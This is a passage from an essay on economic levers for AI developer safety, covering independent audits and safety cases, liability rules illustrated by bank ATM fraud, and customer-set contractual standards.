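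Independent audits address Akerlof's problem more directly because they could let customers reward a careful vendor before anything goes wrong. Auditors need something specific to check, and in September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. If outsiders could examine that documentation and test its claims, buyers would learn things that a SOC 2 report doesn't cover. But a vendor that chooses and pays its auditor may look for a lenient one, and a certificate can badly mislead buyers when its issuer checks little, as happened with TRUSTe's privacy seals.

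Liability has the largest effect in the table because it makes the developer account for harm to people who aren't its customers. In Anderson's example from banking, American banks generally had to refund a disputed cash machine withdrawal unless they could prove the customer wrong, while British customers often had to prove the bank wrong. American banks suffered less fraud despite spending less on security, because they had a reason to spend the money well. AI cases will be harder, since victims must show which agent caused the damage and why the developer was at fault. Even full liability can't make a company pay more than it owns, so it leaves much of the problem of catastrophic harm unsolved.

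Customers could set shared standards for developers without waiting for new laws. Within the limits of competition law, banks and other large companies could agree on a short list of requirements and refuse to renew contracts with developers that didn't meet them. They could draw on government agencies' work, and any voluntary practice would become binding on a vendor once it was in a contract. The American agencies' practices already cover containment, monitoring and shutdown, and Britain's AI Security Institute is working with developers on voluntary practices that could later inform formal standards, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

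Customers who demand a safety standard would have to be willing to reject developers that refuse to meet it. If every developer refused, a bank that depended on AI would probably sign anyway, and developers know this. The demand is more credible if at least one good vendor already meets the standard or if customers have a second supplier ready. The standard would also have to include measures that mainly protect outsiders, such as secure test environments. Customers have less reason to insist on these than on encryption of their own files, so a standard written only by customers would probably leave out some of the measures the public needs most.
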